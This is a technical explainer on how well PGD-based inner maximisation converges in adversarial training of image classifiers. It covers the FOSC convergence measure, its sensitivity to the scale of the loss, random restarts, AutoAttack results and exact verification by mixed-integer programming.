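# How well the inner maximisation of adversarial training converges, and what that guarantees about the trained model

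## Adversarial training as two nested optimisation problems

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do not change its answers. Before the model learns from a training image, an algorithm searches for the alteration, within a fixed limit, that makes the model's error on that image as large as possible. This search is the inner optimisation problem. The outer problem is to find model parameters that keep the error low on the altered images. In practice the algorithm solves the inner problem only approximately, and the trained model's robustness depends partly on how good the approximation is.

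An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the model's answer. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a human.

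To search for such inputs, an algorithm needs a number to push up. That number is usually the cross-entropy loss. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ, and converts the scores to probabilities by p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If y is the correct class, the loss is

L = −ln p(y).

The loss is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For the original panda image, the loss was −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. After the change, the network gave "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%, so the loss was at least 4.96.

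The search also needs a limit, because an unrestricted change could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. If x₀ is the clean input and r is the perturbation added to it, the usual rule allows r to change each coordinate by at most ε, written ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε. The set of inputs this permits is called the ε-ball around x₀, although with this measure of distance it is a box. Two datasets, each with its usual ε, recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and ε is usually 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Its ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values of a colour channel. The limit can be much larger for MNIST because nearly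 all its pixels are close to black or white, so a reader can still make out the digit after the change. An ε above 0.5 would be too large even for MNIST, because it would allow any image to be turned uniformly grey.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two searches into one formula, which most later work takes as its starting point:

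min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E over (x₀, y) ~ D of [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x₀ + r, y) ].

L(θ, x₀ + r, y) is the loss of a network with parameters θ on the perturbed input, judged against the original label y. The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation r with the highest loss. E averages these maximum losses over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution D, giving the robust loss ρ(θ). The outer minimisation finds the parameters θ with the lowest robust loss. The whole distribution D is never available, so in practice the average is taken over n training examples, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) write the objective in that form from the start in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*.

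A small ρ limits the share of images on which any attack within the ε-ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. If the highest loss in the ball around an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class more than half the probability at every point in the ball, so the image has no adversarial example there. Since ρ is the average of these worst-case losses and losses are never negative, the share of images whose worst-case loss reaches ln 2 is at most ρ/ln 2. If ρ is 0.07, for instance, at most about a tenth of images are open to attack.

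This guarantee is about the true maximum. An attack that reaches a loss of 0.1 gives a lower bound of 0.1 on that maximum, but a guarantee requires an upper bound.

### FGSM and PGD

Random perturbations do not get close to the maximum, so the attack has to use the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one kind of network on MNIST with random noise of size ε = 0.25 added to the pixels. These networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise, while a network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so zero-mean noise does not, on average, move the input in the direction that raises the loss.

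The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at x₀. For small r the loss is roughly linear,

L(θ, x₀ + r, y) ≈ L(θ, x₀, y) + Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ,

and since each rᵢ may range freely between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when every rᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. So

r = ε · sign(g).

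The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large rise in loss.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the pixels. Each component of the gradient keeps the same sign throughout the ε-ball, so the corner FGSM chooses is the worst one. In Goodfellow and colleagues' example of telling 3s from 7s, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of such a model from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient can change sign between x₀ and the corner, and the gradient at x₀ is then a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

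Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks again after every step. (The name comes from minimisation; here the method climbs.) It runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting point at random in the ε-ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α, smaller than ε, in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. If a coordinate has left the ε-ball, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. Where pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, enforce that too.
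5. Repeat from the second item until K steps are done.

As a formula, with xₖ for the point after k steps and Π for the projection,

xₖ = Π( xₖ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ₋₁, y)) ),

where the random starting point takes the place of x₀ in the first step.

In a two-pixel image x₀ = (0.50, 0.20), with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, the first pixel may lie between 0.40 and 0.60 and the second between 0.10 and 0.30. Suppose the random start is (0.58, 0.17) and the gradient there is (2.0, −0.5). The signs are plus and minus, so the step leads to (0.62, 0.13). The first pixel is now out of bounds, and projection returns it to 0.60, which completes one PGD step at (0.60, 0.13). If the gradient at this new point is (1.5, 0.4), the next step raises the second pixel back to 0.17, while projection keeps the first at 0.60. If the signs at x₀ were also plus and minus, FGSM would move directly from x₀ to (0.60, 0.10)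 and would not compute a second gradient that could reverse the second pixel's direction.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and seven steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8. These searches are short. Seven steps of 2 can change a pixel value by at most 14, which is enough to get from the centre of the box to any face but not from one face to the opposite one, 16 away. Adding steps may not help. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, often below what a better-tuned search reaches. They also note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, which are easier to optimise.

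### One round of training

A round of adversarial training begins with a small random batch of training images. The procedure holds the parameters θ fixed and runs PGD on each image, which yields a perturbation for every one. It then puts the perturbed images in place of the clean ones, keeps the original labels, and computes the average loss on them. Now the roles change: the perturbed images stay fixed, and the parameters move. For a batch of m images and a learning rate η,

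θ ← θ − η · (1/m) Σᵢ ∇θ L(θ, x₀ᵢ + rᵢ, yᵢ).

This is an ordinary training step, except that the images are perturbed. The procedure then discards the perturbations, because the updated network has different weak points, and moves on to the next batch. Training takes many epochs, or passes through the whole training set. Wang and colleagues ran 120 in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments. Each image gets a new random start in every epoch, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from using several starts per batch.

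Adversarial training with a seven-step PGD attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. This tempts practitioners to use fewer steps.

The original version of adversarial training required less computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. This result measures resistance to FGSM, and a stronger attack might have found more errors.

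### Where the approximation enters

The loss of a deep network is not concave in its input, so a local maximum within the ε-ball is not guaranteed to be the global one, as it would be for a concave function. The ball can contain many separate local maxima, and PGD moves towards one near its starting point. It also stops after K steps, whether or not it has reached that maximum. The parameter update still uses the point PGD returns as if it were the worst case.

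Training can reduce the loss PGD finds without reducing the worst-case loss. Suppose that for some image PGD finds a peak with loss 0.4, while another peak elsewhere in the ball has loss 2.0. The update lowers the first peak to 0.3. The logged loss falls, but the worst-case loss for that image is still about 2.0, and could even have risen. The difference between the true maximum and the loss PGD found, here 1.6 before the update, is the optimality gap. It cannot be measured during training because the true maximum is unknown.

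Two methods partly check how well the inner maximisation has converged. Wang and colleagues proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the loss could rise within the ε-ball if the gradient at the current point held throughout. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found local maxima with similar loss, which is encouraging, though every restart could have missed a higher maximum. The standard justification for the parameter update is Danskin's theorem, a classical result on differentiating a maximum, which assumes an exact maximiser.

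### Solving the problems and being robust

An attack can solve the inner problem well even when the classifier is useless. Mądry and colleagues observed that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. If a network's output does not depend on its input, every point in the ε-ball gives the same loss, so any point solves the inner maximisation. Mądry and colleagues therefore insist that the minimum of the outer problem must also be low. For a given set of allowed perturbations, how low it can be depends on the architecture, and in their experiments the loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew.

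The outer problem can likewise look solved when it is not, if the attack used in training is weak and the loss on its examples is the only measurement. Even a network with a truly low robust loss on its 50,000 training images may not generalise to new ones.

Robustness on new data is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. The standard test today is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks to avoid tuning by hand. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's output scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes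 the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the output scores and needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

The table gives accuracies for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. The AutoAttack figures come from Croce and Hein, who tested networks from the same work with slightly different clean accuracies (98.53% and 87.14%).

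| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training (40; 7) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Longer PGD (100 steps, 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |

These networks did well, in that the last row is close to the one above it, but others did not. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy but 0.00% against the full AutoAttack. Even on the MNIST network in the table, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while neither version of PGD got it below 90.57%, so gradient search was missing adversarial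 examples that random search could find.

Robust accuracy has improved considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The mean accuracy under AutoAttack across 98 models is 53.44%.

All of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in the ε-ball changes the network's answer for a given image. When both bounds are available, they can be close. For one MNIST network trained with such proofs in mind, 93.96% of test images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack and the proofs covered 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two values.

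## The first-order stationary condition: a measure of convergence

An attack's final loss is a poor guide to how well the search went, because the highest possible loss differs from image to image. If the highest possible loss were 0.05 for an easy image and 3.0 for a hard one, an attack that reached 0.05 would have finished on the easy image but made hardly any progress on the hard one. When Wang and colleagues followed 20 randomly chosen adversarial examples through a PGD attack, the losses levelled off at widely varying values. PGD with a fixed step size can also level off below the maximum, so a loss that has stopped rising doesn't show that the search has succeeded.

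In unconstrained optimisation, the usual test of convergence is the size of the gradient, which is zero at any smooth peak. But in the ε-ball, the loss is often highest on the boundary, where the gradient is not zero because the loss would keep rising if the perturbation could grow. In logistic regression, an extreme case, the gradient of the loss is not zero for any input, although FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation in one step. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, therefore rejected the gradient norm as a criterion for constrained problems. They used a different quantity, which Wang and colleagues applied to adversarial training a year later and called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC).

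### Definition and closed form

Let xₖ be the point the attack has reached, r = xₖ − x₀ its perturbation, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at xₖ. Close to xₖ the loss is roughly linear, so moving to another point x changes it by about ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩. (The angle brackets mean: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products.) FOSC is the largest such change available within the ε-ball:

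FOSC(xₖ) = max over ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩.

FOSC is a number with the same units as the loss. It is never negative, because staying at xₖ gives a change of zero. The first-order stationary condition it is named after holds when FOSC is zero.

No search is necessary to compute the maximum. Since x − xₖ = (x − x₀) − r, and r does not depend on x,

FOSC = max over ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨x − x₀, g⟩ − ⟨r, g⟩.

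The remaining maximum is the one FGSM solves, and its value is ε times the sum of the |gⱼ|. Writing ‖g‖₁ for that sum,

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨r, g⟩.

At the clean image, r is zero and FOSC equals ε‖g‖₁, the rise in loss that the linear approximation behind FGSM predicts. Tracking FOSC during an attack takes little extra computation, because PGD already computes g at xₖ to take its next step. Only the final point requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network.

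The same expression, split into coordinates, is

FOSC = Σⱼ |gⱼ| (ε − sign(gⱼ) rⱼ).

The bracket is the distance the coordinate can still move in the direction that raises the loss. It lies between 0 and 2ε. The factor |gⱼ| is the slope in that direction.

Suppose that ε = 0.1, g = (2, −1) and r = (0.1, 0.02). The first coordinate has a positive slope and is already at its upper limit, so it contributes 2 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0. The second has a negative slope, so the loss rises as the coordinate falls. It can still fall by 0.12, from 0.02 to −0.1, so it contributes 1 × 0.12 = 0.12. FOSC is therefore 0.12. The closed form gives the same value, 0.1 × 3 − (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.12. The gradient norm ‖g‖₁ is 3, and two thirds of it comes from the first coordinate, which is already at its limit.

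Pixels must usually stay between 0 and 1 as well, and the formula above ignores this. The correction is to replace the two ends of each coordinate's range by

lⱼ = max(0, x₀ⱼ − ε) and uⱼ = min(1, x₀ⱼ + ε),

where x₀ⱼ is the clean value of pixel j. A pixel with a positive gradient then contributes gⱼ(uⱼ − xₖⱼ), and one with a negative gradient contributes |gⱼ|(xₖⱼ − lⱼ). If the second pixel in the example had a clean value of 0.05, its current value would be 0.07. It could fall only to 0, so FOSC would be 0.07 instead of 0.12.

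On MNIST the correction can be large, because most pixels in the clean images are black (value 0) and ε is 0.3. A black pixel whose gradient is negative adds 0.3|gⱼ| to the uncorrected FOSC even though it cannot become darker, so the uncorrected value can stay well above zero at the best allowed image. Wang and colleagues define FOSC on the ε-ball alone, although they scale their images to [0, 1].

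### Origin in the Frank-Wolfe gap

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the Frank-Wolfe gap with the sign reversed, because an attack maximises the loss rather than minimising it. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published their algorithm for constrained optimisation in 1956.

1. Compute the gradient g at the current point xₖ.
2. Find the allowed point v at which the linear approximation to the loss is highest. For the ε-ball this is v = x₀ + ε · sign(g).
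3. Move part of the way from xₖ towards v, and repeat.

The gap is ⟨v − xₖ, g⟩, the increase that the linear approximation predicts for a full step from xₖ to v. The algorithm already computes v and g in every round, so the gap requires almost no extra computation. *New Analysis and Results for the Frank-Wolfe Method* (2013) traces the bound behind the gap to the 1956 paper and notes that Demyanov and Rubinov used the gap extensively in convergence proofs as early as 1970.

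That early work concerned functions with a single peak or valley. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, used the gap to measure distance from stationarity for other functions too. He proved that if the gradient does not change too abruptly, the smallest gap the algorithm reaches in t steps is at most a constant divided by √t. Chen and colleagues proved a similar rate for an attack that replaces g with a running average of recent gradients. Reducing the bound to a tenth requires a hundred times as many steps. Their theorem covers Frank-Wolfe steps whose size depends on the planned number of steps, but not the fixed sign steps of the usual PGD.

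Chen and colleagues also show experimentally that an attack can succeed long before it converges. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.05, trying to make it assign each image to a chosen wrong class. Both PGD and their Frank-Wolfe attack succeeded on every image, but the largest pixel change averaged 0.049 for PGD and 0.019 for Frank-Wolfe. If no pixel has moved by more than 0.019, every bracket in the coordinate form is at least 0.031, so FOSC is at least 0.031‖g‖₁. This is at least 62% of the value that the same gradient would give at the clean image, so the inner maximisation is far from solved.

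The derivation carries over to other limits on the perturbation. If the limit is ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε for some norm p, the closed form becomes

FOSC = ε‖g‖_q − ⟨r, g⟩, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖g‖_q, the dual of the p-norm, is the largest value of ⟨v, g⟩ over all vectors v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1. Chen and colleagues derive the maximising v from Hölder's inequality. For p = 2, the Euclidean norm, q is also 2 and the best move from x₀ is a step of length ε along the gradient. For p = 1, the dual norm is the largest |gⱼ|. With g = (2, −1), r = (0.08, 0.02) and ε = 0.1, FOSC is 0.16 under the maximum norm and about 0.084 under the Euclidean norm, because the Euclidean ball is smaller.

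Pixel limits are harder to include under these norms because moving one coordinate reduces how far the others can move. For p = 1, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) solves the linear problem by moving pixels to the ends of their ranges in decreasing order of |gⱼ| until the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

Wang and colleagues describe FOSC as affine invariant and not tied to any choice of norm. Lacoste-Julien makes the same claim for the gap and specifies that the invariance is to affine transformations of the domain, such as a change in the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, ε and r become 255 times larger and g becomes 255 times smaller, so FOSC stays the same, although the gradient norm changes. The invariance does not extend to a change in the units of the output.

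### When FOSC is zero

Every term in the coordinate form is zero or positive, so FOSC can be zero only if every term is zero. Wang and colleagues name two ways this happens. Either the gradient is zero and xₖ is a stationary point inside the ball, or r = ε · sign(g) and xₖ is at the corner the gradient points to.

FOSC is also zero when some coordinates are pushed outwards against their limits and the rest sit at intermediate values where their slope is zero, a natural outcome in an image with thousands of pixels. In the worked example, moving the second coordinate to −0.1 would bring FOSC to zero if the gradient kept its signs. So would a gradient of (2, 0) at the original point. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives these conditions for each coordinate from the general theory of constrained optimisation. The gradient must be zero for a coordinate away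 from its limit, and must either push outwards or be zero for a coordinate at its limit.

FOSC = 0 is necessary for a local maximum but not sufficient, since the gradient is also zero at a minimum or a saddle point. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) makes the same point about the gap in general.

### A bound on the optimality gap, if the loss is concave

A function is concave if each of its tangent planes lies on or above its graph. If the loss is concave on the ε-ball, the linear approximation at xₖ never predicts too small a loss, so for every allowed x

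L(x) ≤ L(xₖ) + ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩.

This holds in particular for the worst allowed input x*. FOSC is the maximum of the last term over all allowed inputs, so

L(x*) − L(xₖ) ≤ ⟨x* − xₖ, g⟩ ≤ FOSC(xₖ).

The left-hand side is the optimality gap. With a concave loss and a FOSC of 0.12, no allowed perturbation could raise the loss by more than 0.12. *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) gives the same two-step argument for minimising convex functions. Lacoste-Julien adds a local version. If xₖ lies in a convex part of the ball where the loss is concave, FOSC still bounds how far the loss at xₖ is below the highest loss in that part.

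The bound on the optimality gap can fail when the loss is not concave. For example, if a single pixel can change by r, with |r| ≤ ε = 0.1, and the loss is 0.2 + 100r², then the slope at r = 0 is zero, so FOSC is zero. The loss is 0.2 at that point but 1.2 at either end of the range, so the optimality gap is 1.0.

Even logistic regression has a loss of this shape. For a classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. In logistic regression m is a linear function of the pixels, so the loss is convex, meaning that every tangent plane lies on or below the graph. The inequality is then reversed, and FOSC is a lower bound on the optimality gap. For example, if the margin at the clean image is 2 and the worst allowed perturbation lowers it by 3, to −1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31. The optimality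 gap at the clean image is therefore 1.19, but FOSC there is only 0.36.

Deep networks often use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear in its input, and on each linear piece the cross-entropy loss is convex, as in logistic regression. The loss can also be concave on a piece only if it is constant there, so it is never exactly concave on an ε-ball unless it is constant throughout the ball. It may still be roughly concave over the whole ball, because it can bend downwards where two pieces meet. In that case FOSC may be a reasonable estimate of the gap, but it is not a proven bound.

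### Dependence on the scale of the loss

A measure of convergence should not change when nothing relevant to the attack has changed. FOSC changes when all of a classifier's output scores are multiplied by 10. The highest score remains the highest after this scaling, so the classifier's decisions and the set of adversarial examples in the ε-ball stay the same.

With two classes the gradient of the loss is

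g = −∇m / (1 + eᵐ),

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. At a correctly classified point with m = 2, the loss gradient is about 0.12 times the margin's gradient in size. After the scores grow tenfold, the margin is 20 and its gradient is ten times larger, so the factor becomes 10/(1 + e²⁰), or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. FOSC is proportional to the size of g, so it falls by the same factor of nearly six million. The table shows what this does to the logistic regression example.

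| | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the clean image | 2 | 20 |
| Lowest margin in the ε-ball | −1 | −10 |
| Loss at the clean image | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Highest loss in the ε-ball | 1.31 | 10.0 |
| Optimality gap at the clean image | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| FOSC at the clean image | 0.36 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The optimality gap has grown more than eightfold, while FOSC has fallen almost to zero. Judged by FOSC, the clean image looks like a nearly perfect solution to the rescaled classifier's inner maximisation, although the search has not begun.

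At misclassified points, rescaling increases FOSC instead. For a margin of −2, the factor rises from 0.88 to about 10, so FOSC becomes about eleven times larger. Rescaling therefore changes which examples in a batch look converged, as well as the overall level of FOSC.

In exact arithmetic, PGD would visit the same points on both classifiers in this two-class case, but the values of FOSC would be very different. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) points out that a positive factor does not change the sign. On a computer, a small enough gradient rounds to zero, so PGD stops moving and FOSC is exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network for which nearly every gradient coordinate rounded to zero, and PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the output scores by a constant.

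Ordinary training can produce the same effect without deliberate rescaling. Once a network classifies an example correctly, training can reduce the loss further by enlarging the weights, and *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) identifies this growth as a cause of vanishing gradients in PGD. FOSC may therefore fall between epochs because the network has become more confident, even if the inner maximisation has not improved.

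This makes any fixed threshold hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that stops the attack on an example once its FOSC falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and declines to zero. They suggest estimating the starting value from the average FOSC of a batch of FGSM examples, which adapts the threshold to the network at the start but not to later changes in scale. *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) uses the same FOSC formula and a threshold that declines in the same way to fine-tune CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

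Lacoste-Julien mentions two other standard measures of stationarity. One restricts the maximum in the gap to points near xₖ, and the other divides the distance covered by a projected gradient step by the step size. Both also shrink with the gradient when the loss becomes flatter, so switching to either does not help.

### Dividing by the gradient norm

One possible remedy is to divide FOSC by the rise that the same gradient would predict from the centre of the ball:

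R = FOSC / (ε‖g‖₁) = 1 − ⟨r, g⟩ / (ε‖g‖₁).

This ratio is derived here from the closed form and is not an established measure, so how it behaves on trained networks is an open question. R is 0 in the corner the gradient points to, 1 at the clean image and 2 in the opposite corner. In the worked example it is 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so R stays the same. In the table's example, R would be 1 at the clean image in both columns, which is correct because the attack has made no progress there.

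Traffic planners normalise the Frank-Wolfe gap in a similar way when they compute how drivers spread over a road network. *Computationally-Efficient Decomposition Heuristic for the Static Traffic Assignment Problem* (2022) explains that they take the total travel time on the current routes, subtract what the total would be if everyone took the routes that are quickest at current speeds, and divide the difference by that second total. This denominator cannot approach zero, because every journey takes time, but a classifier's gradient norm can.

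As a result, R fails at peaks inside the ball. Suppose the loss for a single pixel peaks at r = 0.03, with ε = 0.1. R is about 0.7 just below the peak, where the slope is positive, about 1.3 just above it, where the slope is negative, and undefined at the peak itself. FOSC correctly approaches zero as r approaches the peak from either side. R is also not in the units of the loss, so it does not bound the optimality gap even when the loss is concave.

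With more than two classes, R is not fully independent of the scale of the scores either. Enlarging the scores shifts the gradient's weight towards the highest-scoring wrong class, which can change the direction of g. Computing FOSC on a different loss avoids this. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, the second loss in AutoAttack, divides the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so neither the loss nor its FOSC depends on the scale. However, the attack in adversarial training normally maximises cross-entropy, and a point can be stationary for one loss but not the other.

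*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs FOSC with a measure that uses only gradient signs. It takes the signs at every step of the attack, computes the cosine similarity between each pair of steps, and averages the results. The value is 1 if no sign ever changes. The measure shows how straight the attack's path was, but not whether the attack converged. For example, three steps of 0.01 from the centre of a ball with ε = 0.1 score 1 if the signs stay constant, although every pixel has moved only 30% of the way to its limit and R is still 0.7.

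Li and colleagues read a high FOSC as a sign of gradient masking, but the rescaled classifier shows that gradients can also be misleading when FOSC is close to zero. Recording ‖g‖₁ and R alongside FOSC is therefore safer. If FOSC and R are both small, the point is near the corner of the ball that matches the signs of its gradient. If FOSC and ‖g‖₁ are tiny while R is around 1, the attack may have found a peak inside the ball, or it may be stuck on a plateau created by an overconfident network. Rerunning the attack with the scores divided by 10 or 100 can help distinguish a peak from a plateau, because it restores a usable gradient on the plateau.

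## From a stationary point to the true worst case

An attack can converge without showing how robust the network is. Its FOSC can be zero at a point where the loss is far below the global maximum. Even if the loss there is high, a better search might succeed on images where this one failed. The input with the highest loss in the ε-ball can also be one that the network classifies correctly. These gaps have different causes, and closing one does not close the others.

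### Local maxima and the global maximum

Suppose a single pixel can change by r, with r between −1 and 1, and the loss is r² − 0.5r. (Adding a constant would make this loss non-negative, like cross-entropy, without affecting the argument.) The slope is 2r − 0.5, and FOSC is zero at three points.

| r | Slope | FOSC | Loss | Optimality gap | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | Global maximum |
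| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.0625 | 1.5625 | Minimum |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Local maximum |

PGD moves away from the minimum, so it ends at −1 if it starts to the left of 0.25 and at 1 if it starts to the right. A uniformly random start therefore reaches the global maximum, at −1, 62.5% of the time. Restarting the attack several times and keeping the result with the highest loss improves these odds. The probability that five restarts all miss the global maximum is 0.375⁵, or about 0.7%.

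Restarts work well here because most starting points lead to the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ε-ball around each image, and let every run continue until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For each image, the final losses lay close together, without outliers. The points PGD reached were nevertheless about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two of these points, which suggests separate peaks rather than one broad plateau.

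Mądry and colleagues concluded that gradient methods can handle the inner maximisation. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD, and compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand adversaries with limited computing power. They also acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist.

If none of the experiment's 100,000 random starts reaches such a maximum, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead to it. But a region with that small a share of the volume can still be wide. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a box that spans 98.5% of the allowed range of every pixel fills only about a hundred-thousandth of the ε-ball.

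The similarity of the final losses is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the loss of a CIFAR-10 image were the average of r² − 0.5r over its 3,072 pixel values, with r measured in units of ε. From a random start, PGD would move each pixel value to one end of its range independently of the others, and about 62.5% of them would reach the end with the higher loss. The final loss would be about 1.125 in nearly every run, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The best of 100,000 runs would reach about 1.16, although the true maximum is 1.5. Perturbations from different runs would be about 86° apart, and the loss would dip between them. This imaginary loss reproduces the pattern that Mądry and colleagues observed, even though PGD always ends far below the maximum. The pixels in a real network interact, so its loss may not behave this way, but the restart experiment alone cannot rule that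 out.

### Exact verification

More restarts, more steps or a different search method can raise the highest loss found, but they cannot show that no higher loss exists. An exhaustive search can show this for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The method works for networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as ReLU units.

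Let v be the input of a ReLU unit and h = max(v, 0) its output.

1. Compute limits l and u such that l ≤ v ≤ u for every allowed perturbation of the image.
2. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero. If l ≥ 0, the output always equals the input. Neither case needs a 0-or-1 variable.
3. For every other unit, introduce a variable a that is 0 or 1, and require h ≥ v, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ v − l(1 − a).
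4. Ask a solver for an allowed input at which some wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

With a = 1 the constraints force h = v, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. Choosing a value of a for every unit therefore selects one linear piece of the network. The solver searches through these pieces and uses bounds to discard many of them at once. Unless it runs out of time, it either returns an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues limited the solver to 20 minutes per image.

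The solver determines exactly whether an image can be misclassified within the ε-ball, but it does not give the maximum cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is not piecewise linear. The comparison with PGD therefore uses accuracy rather than loss. The table shows the MNIST networks for which the solver reached an answer on every test image. An image counts as attackable if the network classifies the clean version correctly but an adversarial example exists in the ε-ball around it.

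| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Attackable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Fully connected, PGD training | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
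| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

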